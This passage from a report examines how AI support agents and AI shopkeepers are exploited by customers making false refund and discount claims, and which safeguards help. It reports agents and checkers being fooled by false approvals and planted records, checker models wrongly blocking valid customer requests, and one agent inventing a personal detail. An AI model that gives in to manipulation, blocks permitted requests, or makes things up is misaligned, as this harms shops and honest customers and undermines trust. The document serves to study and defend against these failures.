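The paper also expresses this mathematically. Let *A* be the proposed action, *H* everything that happened before it, and *p* the probability that the action follows the policy, given both. If a checker sees only *A* and estimates that probability, its average squared error is at least:

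E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

Here E means the average and Var the variance. A checker that reads the conversation can remove the variance term, but *p*(1 − *p*) remains because some uncertainty is left even after reading the full history. Suppose 10% of customers who report a broken mug are lying, and their conversations look just like those of honest customers. Then *p* is 0.9 and the remaining error is 0.09, however good the checker is.

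Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 50 airline tasks, with the same model as agent and checker. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four attempts:

| Model | Without PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuard | Added time per task | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 13 seconds | 1.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 19 seconds | 1.6 cents |
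| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 45 seconds | 0.7 cents |

With PolicyGuard, all three models passed every attempt at the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. On the retail tasks, PolicyGuard made little difference for GPT-5.4, which passed 68 of 114 without it and 69 with it. Only seven of those tasks called for a refusal, and the model passed six of them with or without PolicyGuard.

PolicyGuard costs little, but it also blocks some valid requests. In airline tasks where the agent was supposed to act, PolicyGuard blocked 36% to 55% of attempted changes, depending on the model. Some of these blocks were justified, such as when the agent had skipped a step, but others were plainly wrong. Gemini's checker rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not simply said "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but only once with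 it.

Agents usually recovered from a block, and no model completed fewer of these tasks overall. But a real customer might leave rather than answer the extra questions.

### Dishonest customers and shared mistakes

PolicyGuard's main tests assume an honest customer and an agent that may skip a step. Kang and colleagues added three small tests of dishonesty, using GPT-5.4. In two, the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had given approval or that the required checks were already done. In the third, the researchers planted a false approval in the information the agent looked up. PolicyGuard's success on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to between 88% and 96%, compared with between 67% and 75% without it.

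PolicyGuard resisted the customers' lies largely because its instructions were to trust only what tools had confirmed. Those lies were scripted, and none concerned the condition of goods. A shop that applied the same rule to broken mugs would have to refuse every honest customer whose mug broke.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues used the simulated retailer in TACT-Bench to test a version of PolicyGuard against customers who changed tactics. They also tested ToolGuard, which uses coded rules to check the details of each tool call against the shop's records. The six agents' average failure rate fell from 39% to 30% with PolicyGuard and to 31% with ToolGuard. These rates also count refusals of permitted remedies as failures.

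ToolGuard was better than PolicyGuard for honest customers. It raised the researchers' combined score for resisting attacks and completing honest requests by an average of 9 points. PolicyGuard raised the score by an average of 2 points, but slightly lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the airline tests, by contrast, ToolGuard blocked more than 70% of attempted changes and made two of the three models less successful. The two teams used different rules for different businesses, so the quality of the rules may matter as much as the choice of method.

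A second model can also share the first one's faults. PolicyGuard ran on the same model as the agent it checked, and it twice approved an action because it accepted an unsupported statement by the agent. In one case, the agent had said that a gift card would cover a $192 charge, but the card's balance was too low and the booking system rejected the payment. The AI supervisor in Project Vend had the same weakness. It approved most of the shopkeeper's generous requests, and there was no further system to reject them.

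An agent can still do better when a separate copy of the same model reviews its actions. GPT-5.4 passed 58% of the airline tasks this way, compared with 50% when it reviewed its own actions. A reviewing model from a different company might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but Kang and colleagues did not test that combination.

### A refund tool with its own limits

A limit inside the refund tool works even if the customer has convinced both the agent and the checker. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes the same design, in which the language model proposes an action and separate software uses trusted records to decide whether to allow it.

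Consider a shop that lets its AI support agent give each customer up to $100 a year without requiring a return. The agent tells the refund tool which item to refund, how much and why. The tool takes everything else from the shop's records and makes five checks:

1. **Account ownership.** The order belongs to the account that the customer has logged in to. The website supplies the account, so the agent can't name a different one.
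2. **Delivery status.** The record fits the reason. For a lost parcel, the carrier must have recorded the loss. For a returned item, the warehouse must have received it.
3. **Amount paid.** The refund is no more than the customer paid after discounts.
4. **Earlier refunds.** The tool subtracts anything the shop has already given back for the item.
5. **Customer cap.** The customer's remedies without a return, including this one, come to no more than $100 over the past 12 months.

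If the customer doesn't return the item, the tool can refund up to the amount paid minus any earlier refunds for it, but no more than the unused part of the customer's cap of 100. If a request fails only because of the cap, the tool sends it to an employee, since the customer may have a legal right to the money.

Suppose three customers contact the agent. One wants a $36 refund for a lamp the carrier lost. Another returned a kettle and says the $80 refund never came, although the payment record shows the shop paid it last week. The third says a $12 mug arrived cracked and sends a photograph.

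| | Lost lamp | Returned kettle | Cracked mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ownership | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Delivery status | Lost by the carrier | Back at the warehouse | Delivered |
| Amount paid | $36 | $80 | $12 |
| Earlier refunds for the item | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Cap already used | $0 | Does not apply | $20 |
| Most the tool can refund | $36 | $0 | $12 |

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to refund a lamp and a kettle, but the kettle has already been refunded. The refund tool checks the payment record, refunds the lamp at once, and refuses to refund the kettle again. The customer can't change that by arguing, because the agent can't edit the record. The customer may be lying or may not have looked at their card statement, but the agent can give them the date of the earlier refund without deciding which.

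The mug passes all five checks, but none of them shows that it was cracked on arrival, so the shop still has to decide whether to believe the customer. It could sensibly decide in advance to pay every first claim under $20, whether or not the claim is true, because a return would cost more than the mug.

A claim for a $200 coat with a torn sleeve would exceed the cap and go to an employee, who would have the same photograph as the agent and be just as unsure about the claim. To learn more, the employee would have to ask for the coat back, and even an inspection might not show who tore it.

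*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on such checks, makes the general point that their guarantees depend on the facts they start from, which software may judge wrongly. The agent should therefore be unable to create the evidence for its own refunds. If it can mark a parcel as lost, a customer can get around the delivery check by persuading it to do so. The tool should also record each refund before paying it, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

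Coded checks add almost no delay. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), they took a median of 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once, while a typical PolicyGuard check took 8 to 19 seconds. The coded checks also changed the average cost of running the models by less than 4%.

The main risk these safeguards pose to honest customers is a mistake in the rules, which affects everyone in the same situation. Kang and colleagues found that PolicyGuard's AI-written airline checklist fully covered only 34 of the 43 rules in the original policy and gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. PolicyGuard can still consult the original policy, but a coded limit with the same mistake would wrongly charge all of those passengers until someone noticed.

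### One cap for every remedy

Separate limits on refunds, credit and replacements can add up to much more than the shop intended. If a shop allowed each customer $50 in refunds, $50 in credit and $50 in replacements, one customer could collect $150. Commslayer's *New AI agent actions* describes an AI support agent whose refund tool has a maximum percentage, a maximum amount and a daily limit. The agent can also resend an order for free through a separate action.

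The shop should count every remedy towards one total, including discounts and the selling price of free replacements. Otherwise, an agent that can't give a customer one remedy may give them another, as happened in Project Vend when refunds rose while discounts fell.

A cap per customer doesn't limit the total the shop pays. If the cap is $100 and 500 accounts each get $20, the shop loses $10,000 without any account reaching the cap. A daily limit on the agent's total refunds and discounts, like a support team's goodwill budget, would stop this sooner. Once the agent reaches that limit, further requests should go to staff.

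An AI shopkeeper that orders goods on request should collect payment before placing the order, as Claudius did in the second phase of Project Vend. Otherwise, a customer could request a $60 tungsten cube and then change their mind, leaving the shop with a cube that nobody else wants.

The ordering tool also needs a minimum margin, because the shop still loses $20 if the customer pays $40 in advance for the cube. The tool should accept only real money or credit that someone has paid for, since an agent may be able to invent credit.

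### Human approval

Businesses had approval limits for refunds long before they had AI agents. Microsoft's *Approve check and credit card refunds* explains how call centres using its Dynamics AX 2012 software could require manual approval for refunds above a set amount.

Payment companies now offer similar controls for AI agents. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that pause or block a refund if it is too large, if an AI agent requested it, or if too many requests have arrived in a short time. The last rule can catch a series of small claims. By default, only administrators can change the rules, so a customer gains nothing by persuading the agent that the limit is higher.

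Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes how Fin, an AI support agent from the software company Intercom, can wait for an employee to review a case and make a decision while it continues to handle the conversation. An angry or charming customer therefore has less influence on the decision. But Fin's summary may repeat a customer's false claim as fact, so the employee should also see the carrier's record and the customer's photograph.

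Reviewers can also fall into the habit of approving everything. If 2% of the refunds in their queue are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all is right 98% of the time and works faster than a careful colleague. A manager can't detect this from the approval rate. A better check would be to add test cases with known errors to the queue and count how many each reviewer catches.

Reviewers need enough time to examine each case. At three minutes each, 600 cases a day take 30 hours of work, while 100 take five. A low threshold for human approval can therefore provide less protection than a higher one if it sends staff so many cases that they have only seconds for each. It also makes more honest customers wait.

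### Where companies have drawn the line

Companies' public descriptions from 2025 and 2026 show several ways to divide work between AI agents and employees, but include few limits on what the agents can grant. In Walmart's *Retail Rewired* (2025), an AI assistant verifies the caller's account, finds recent orders and prepares the case before an employee resolves it. Two months earlier, Walmart (2025) had described its support agents as "increasingly, acting autonomously" on routine work. Neither description includes a refund limit.

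AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes AI agents that can process refunds without human intervention. In an example from Fin, the agent automatically refunds customers for confirmed damage below a threshold such as $100 and sends larger claims to staff. Both companies are advertising what a shop could do with their software, and the $100 is an illustration rather than a client's real limit.

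The clearest published threshold is the A$500 limit that the insurer Allianz sets on claims handled by its AI agents. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the system, which since July 2025 has handled Australian claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Seven agents check the customer's cover and the weather, look for signs of fraud, and work out a payment, but an employee makes the final decision.

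Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that experienced staff handle claims that may be rejected and employees are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations. For claims under A$500, processing time fell from about seven days to less than one. Allianz uses more automation in German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims without staff in 2025.

| System | What the AI does | What staff do | Threshold |
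|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart customer support | Prepares the case | Resolve it | Not published |
| Fin's example for shops | Pays small damage claims | Decide larger ones | $100, as an illustration |
| Allianz food claims, Australia | Checks the claim and works out a payment | Make the final decision | A$500 |
| Allianz pet claims, Germany | Processes about half of claims alone | Handle uncertain cases | Not published |

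Allianz's food claims pose the same problem as the cracked mug. Weather records can confirm that a storm hit the customer's area, but not what was in the fridge. Sending possible rejections to experienced staff protects honest customers from a wrong refusal. It does less to stop a false claim when the AI recommends payment, since an employee may approve it in seconds.

### Reviewing decisions afterwards

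Reviewing refunds after they are paid seldom recovers the money, but it can reveal a fault before many customers exploit it. The review should include a random sample as well as large or unusual refunds, because ordinary refunds can also be wrong. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

The sample should include refusals as well, because the shop's accounts don't show which of them were wrong.

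Reviewers also need to read what the agent promised. PolicyGuard checks a refund when the agent tries to pay it, but neither PolicyGuard nor the refund tool stops the agent from promising one in a message. By comparing promises with payments, a shop can find customers who are waiting for money it never sent, and correct the agent before another customer relies on a similar promise.

Allianz uses dashboards to compare its AI's recommendations with the final outcomes. This comparison can reveal the AI's mistakes only if employees decide independently. If they approve whatever the AI recommends, the dashboard will show almost perfect agreement even when many payments are wrong.

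## Which abuses AI agents are most exposed to

Safeguards cost money and slow down honest customers, so a shop needs to know which abuses to guard against first. An AI agent makes some abuses much easier and hardly affects others. A customer who returns a worn dress still has to get it past an inspector, but one who wants $20 for a late parcel may only have to persuade the agent.

### Five questions to ask about each abuse

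1. **Can the shop's own records settle the decisive fact?** The order database shows whether a return deadline has passed, but not whether a mug arrived cracked.
2. **May the agent grant the remedy alone?** If an employee or a refund tool can still say no, persuading the agent isn't enough.
3. **How cheap is another attempt?** A customer whom a clerk refuses in person has to come back and face the same people. Online, a new chat takes seconds.
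4. **Does one weakness repeat in every copy of the agent?** A shop may run hundreds of conversations at once on the same model and instructions.
5. **How large is the loss, and can the shop recover it?** A shop can cancel an order before dispatch, but it seldom gets a paid refund back.

A shop's records protect it only if software makes the agent follow them. In roughly 12 of the 17 scenarios that Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote for TACT-Bench, the simulated retailer's records were enough to decide whether to grant the request, but the models still failed often. For example, Mistral-Large-3 reissued a gift-card balance to a new email address even though its policy forbade this.

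Invented figures can illustrate the danger of identical copies. Suppose a false excuse persuades one clerk in ten. If 1,000 customers try it, about 100 succeed. Now suppose one false excuse in ten persuades an AI agent, but works nearly every time. A customer who picks an excuse at random still has about a 10% chance. But if someone posts a working excuse online and 1,000 customers use it, nearly all of them succeed.

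Real agents are less uniform than that, since the models in DRIP-R often decided the same case differently on a second run. A shop that finds the weakness can also fix it in every copy at once, which it can't do with clerks.

### Estimating the loss

Five numbers determine how much a shop loses to an abuse:

loss = *N* × *a* × *s* × *V* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of claims, *a* the share that are abusive, *s* the share of abusive claims that succeed, *V* their average value and *u* the share of that value the shop never recovers.

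The table applies the formula to a month of refund and goodwill requests at one shop, first with human staff and then with an AI agent. Only the 28% comes from a test. It is Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate in TACT-Bench against customers with planned tactics, and it probably overstates how often abuse succeeds because it also counts wrong refusals.

| | Human desk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 (assumed) | 12,000 (assumed) |
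| Share abusive | 5% (assumed) | 8% (assumed) |
| Success rate | 40% (assumed) | 28% (simulation) |
| Average value | $40 (assumed) | $40 (assumed) |
| Share not recovered | 95% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) |
| Monthly loss | $7,600 | About $10,200 |

In this example the agent is harder to fool than the staff, but it loses about a third more because more people try. It would lose less than the staff if its abusive share were below about 6%. Tests with simulated customers can't show how much that share rises when a shop puts an agent in charge.

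A shop has most control over the value of each remedy. If the refund tool capped each remedy at $20, the agent's loss would fall to at most about $5,100 at the same success rate. Even if every abusive claim succeeded, the loss would be at most about $18,200, compared with $36,500 without the cap.

The formula leaves out the wages the agent saves and the refunds it wrongly denies to honest people. It also describes an ordinary month. When an excuse that works spreads online, the abusive share and the success rate rise together. If they rose to 20% and 90% (both invented figures), the same agent would lose about $82,000.

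### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt had the same chance *s* of success and earlier attempts made no difference, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

In IBM's retail test, a single attack on GPT-4o succeeded 2.5% of the time. Nakash and colleagues measured a 6.7% chance of at least one success in four attempts. If attempts were independent, that chance would be 9.6% in four attempts and about 40% in twenty.

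By itself, that gap means little. GPT-4o gave way in three of 120 runs, twice on one task and once on another. The formula predicts failures on about three of the 30 tasks, and there were two. The other models provide better evidence:

| Agent | One attempt | Within four, if independent | Within four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 10% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8% | 50% | 26.7% |
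| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 52% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.3% | 56% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.7% | 78% | 46.7% |

Failures therefore cluster, with some requests succeeding often and others hardly ever. Repeating a request gains a customer less than the formula predicts if the agent handles that request well, and much more if the agent handles it badly. On the two tasks where GPT-4o failed at all, attacks worked in three of eight runs. At that rate, a customer who tried four times would succeed at least once 85% of the time.

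This test does not support an estimate for twenty attempts. If GPT-4o's other 28 tasks were completely safe, the rate would never rise above 6.7%. But 112 runs without a success are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.6% per attempt, which would give 41% over twenty attempts.

The retail tasks tested whether the agent skipped an identity check, so they can indicate how failures cluster but not how often refund claims succeed. The simulated attackers also didn't learn from earlier attempts. A real customer would change the story after a refusal and would probably find the agent's weakness sooner.

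For a shop, this makes it more urgent to find the requests its agent handles poorly than to count retries. A limit of three attempts per customer offers little protection if the first customer to succeed tells a thousand others what worked.

### Customers who send their own agents

Attempts at abuse take even less effort when the customer also has an AI agent. People in the United States and Canada created more than 10 million agents with Meta's Muse in the month and a half after its September launch, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). On Black Friday, traffic from agents to retailers' websites grew by 47%, compared with 28% for human shoppers, according to DataDome, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic.

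PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that shopping agents can also flag and cancel unused subscriptions. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, told NPR that Muse had phoned companies for him, cancelling one subscription and negotiating a lower price for another. The calls saved him about $500 a year.

Muse also found in Lindsey's email that a shop had cut the price of some shirts after he bought them. He asked for a price match, and the shop refused. Muse then suggested how to word a request for a one-off courtesy payment, and the shop gave him $54.11 on an order of about $70, even though it had just refused the price match. Lindsey told no lie, so this was not policy abuse, but he said he would never have thought of asking for the payment. NPR doesn't say whether a person or an AI agent approved it.

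Other customers use agents to claim what shops already owe them. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a working mother says she used to skip some returns because they were too annoying. Her agent now handles them, and she got $250 back. Shops have always saved money when customers don't bother with returns, and agents will reduce that saving. In the loss formula, honest claims like hers raise the number of claims and lower the share that are abusive. Rising refunds therefore don't necessarily mean that a shop's customers have become less honest.

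Complaints outside retail may indicate what AI shopkeepers and support agents will face. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. AI tools that draft detailed complaints contributed to the rise, as did new housing laws and greater awareness of consumer rights, but the figures don't separate their effects.

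*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes agents that send more requests from agents that make each request more complex. Limiting how often people can apply helps with volume but is unlikely to help with complexity. The same should be true of shops. A cap on claims would stop an agent that files 50 of them, but not one that writes a single ten-page complaint that takes a reviewer half an hour.

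Longer complaints aren't always better. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026) argues from experience as a consumer advocate that travellers' complaints go wrong when AI helps write them. AI agents acting for customers may lead more people to complain without making their complaints more convincing.

### When agents bargain with agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. 69 employees with $100 each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another for a week, and no human approved the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

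The company also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

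People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, at 4.06 versus 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

The average price in the experiment was about $20, so the buyer's advantage was roughly 12%. A shop that runs a cheap model could lose a similar amount to customers with better ones, and its staff might see nothing odd in the transcripts. Telling the agent to bargain harder may not help, because aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales. A shop can avoid the problem by not letting its agent haggle.

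Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues, so it offers little evidence about deliberate cheating, but one exchange is still worrying. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic calls details like this confabulated and suspects the model was playing the part of a human.

An agent that invents a house move to be sociable could also invent a cracked mug to get a refund. That would be policy abuse, since the claim misstates the facts, but the customer would be committing return fraud only if they knew about the lie. Shops may have to decide who is responsible for such claims. According to NPR, Wells Fargo's terms already make customers who give an agent their account login solely responsible for what the agent does.

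In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a larger simulated market where customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. Every model was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A customer's agent with this bias might also accept a shop's first small goodwill offer, though the experiment involved choosing a business, not arguing over a refund.

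CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* warns that customers' agents often can't tell a copied shop from a real one.

In a later Microsoft experiment, described in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) tried to make a seller lose money. The seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and the buyer valued them at $8 each. When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, neither side lost money in any of 1,000 rounds.

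The researchers then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics, such as invented laws and imaginary technical limits. With these, buyers got sellers to accept a loss in the following share of rounds:

| Seller | Rounds with a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The better models were hard to exploit and resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority. But a sale counted as a loss only if the seller accepted less than $4. A seller that dropped its price from $8 to $4.50 because the buyer pleaded would count as safe, despite giving a 44% discount. The sellers also had an exact value for the beans, whereas an agent considering a goodwill payment has no such number. When there is one, the checkout can enforce it as a minimum price, which would have prevented every loss in the table.

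### The case for AI agents

AI agents compare better with people than the list of AI failures suggests. Human staff give in too, as most of the Queensland bus drivers did when testers asked for a free ride. Shop staff also skip checks when they are busy, and some have allegedly taken bribes. An AI agent doesn't get tired, has no friends to favour and can't pocket a bribe.

An AI agent can also treat customers more evenly. The Queensland drivers favoured white testers, while in DRIP-R the customer's personality had little effect. But when the simulated customers in TACT-Bench gave orders instead of asking politely, Mistral-Large-3's failure rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that the effect of tone differed between models.

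An agent leaves a complete record, so a manager can read every promise and tool call, find the conversations in which a particular excuse worked, and change the instructions the same day. By contrast, stores usually have no record of why a clerk gave in to a customer.

These advantages may well make a properly restricted agent safer than a person at enforcing a rule such as a return deadline. They matter less when there is no rule to apply. An agent that pays out on every plausible hard-luck story loses money even if it is consistent and never tires.

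### Ranking the abuses

The rankings below order abuses by how much more a shop is likely to lose to them with an AI agent than with human staff under the same rules. They assume that the agent can grant small remedies without human approval and that the shop inspects returned goods before it pays refunds.

For an **AI support agent**:

| Rank | Abuse | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
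| 1 | Undeserved discounts, credits and goodwill payments | No record shows what the customer deserves, and asking again costs almost nothing | Moderate |
| 2 | Refund claims that rest on a statement or image | The shop can't check the decisive fact, and the loss is the item's full price | Moderate |
| 3 | False claims of identity or authority | Logins and staff records can settle them, but only if the tools require it | Moderate |
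| 4 | Several accounts for one person | Account linking decides, outside the chat | Low |
| 5 | Wardrobing and switched items | An inspector decides, outside the chat | Moderate |

For an **AI shopkeeper**:

| Rank | Abuse | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undeserved discounts, credits and free goods | The agent sets prices and can create credit, so one loss can exceed the shop's takings | High for 2025 models, low for newer ones |
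| 2 | False claims of identity or authority | A customer who passes for a manager can change what everyone pays | Moderate |
| 3 | Refund claims that rest on a statement or image | The agent can refund freely, but small shops hand over many goods in person | Low |
| 4 | Several accounts for one person | Matters only if the shop runs offers for each customer | Low |
| 5 | Wardrobing and switched items | The shops in the trials sold few goods that people borrow | Low |

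**Discounts and goodwill payments** rank first for both shopkeepers and support agents because evidence from very different settings agrees. Customers in Project Vend got discounts by asking, and agents in ServiceBench often offered compensation after hearing a quarter of the complaint or less. Microsoft's coffee market test found low loss rates, but it doesn't contradict this evidence because it ignored discounts that kept the price above the seller's own valuation.

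A shop can also fix this problem most easily. It owes nobody a goodwill payment, so it can cap them tightly without wronging anyone.

**Unverifiable refund claims** may well cost a support operation more in total. A shop can't cap them as tightly, because many people who report a broken plate are telling the truth and have a legal right to a refund. They rank second because a human clerk couldn't tell which claims are true either. The agent mainly increases the number of claims, since customers can file them at any hour without facing anyone. Fake evidence has also become easier to make. Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026) describes British cases with manipulated pictures of mould and undercooked meat. Once a shop has capped its goodwill payments, these claims are probably the largest problem left.

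**False identity and authority** should rank higher for shopkeepers than for support agents. A support agent works within a customer's account, where the website can handle the login and the refund tool can ignore any claim about a supervisor. In the shop trials, people had to step in to stop impostors who wanted MacBooks for $5 and to reverse the disputed vote for chief executive. This risk would drop to third place for a shopkeeper whose owner can change its instructions only through a separate, authenticated channel.

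**Wardrobing and switched items** rank last only if someone inspects the returned item before the shop issues a refund. If the agent can waive the return or refund the customer early, these abuses become another kind of claim that nobody can check, and they should rank second. TACT-Bench has no scenario with worn or switched goods, so this ranking is based on how returns work, not on tests of agents.

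No scenario in that test covers **one person with several accounts** either. An agent that sees only one conversation can't detect that ten new customers share a bank card, but neither would an online clerk. Customers' own agents could make this abuse easier by taking over the tedious work of opening and tracking the accounts. Delivery addresses and payment cards would still be hard to multiply, so a shop with generous offers for new customers should spend money on linking accounts that share them before working on what its agent says.
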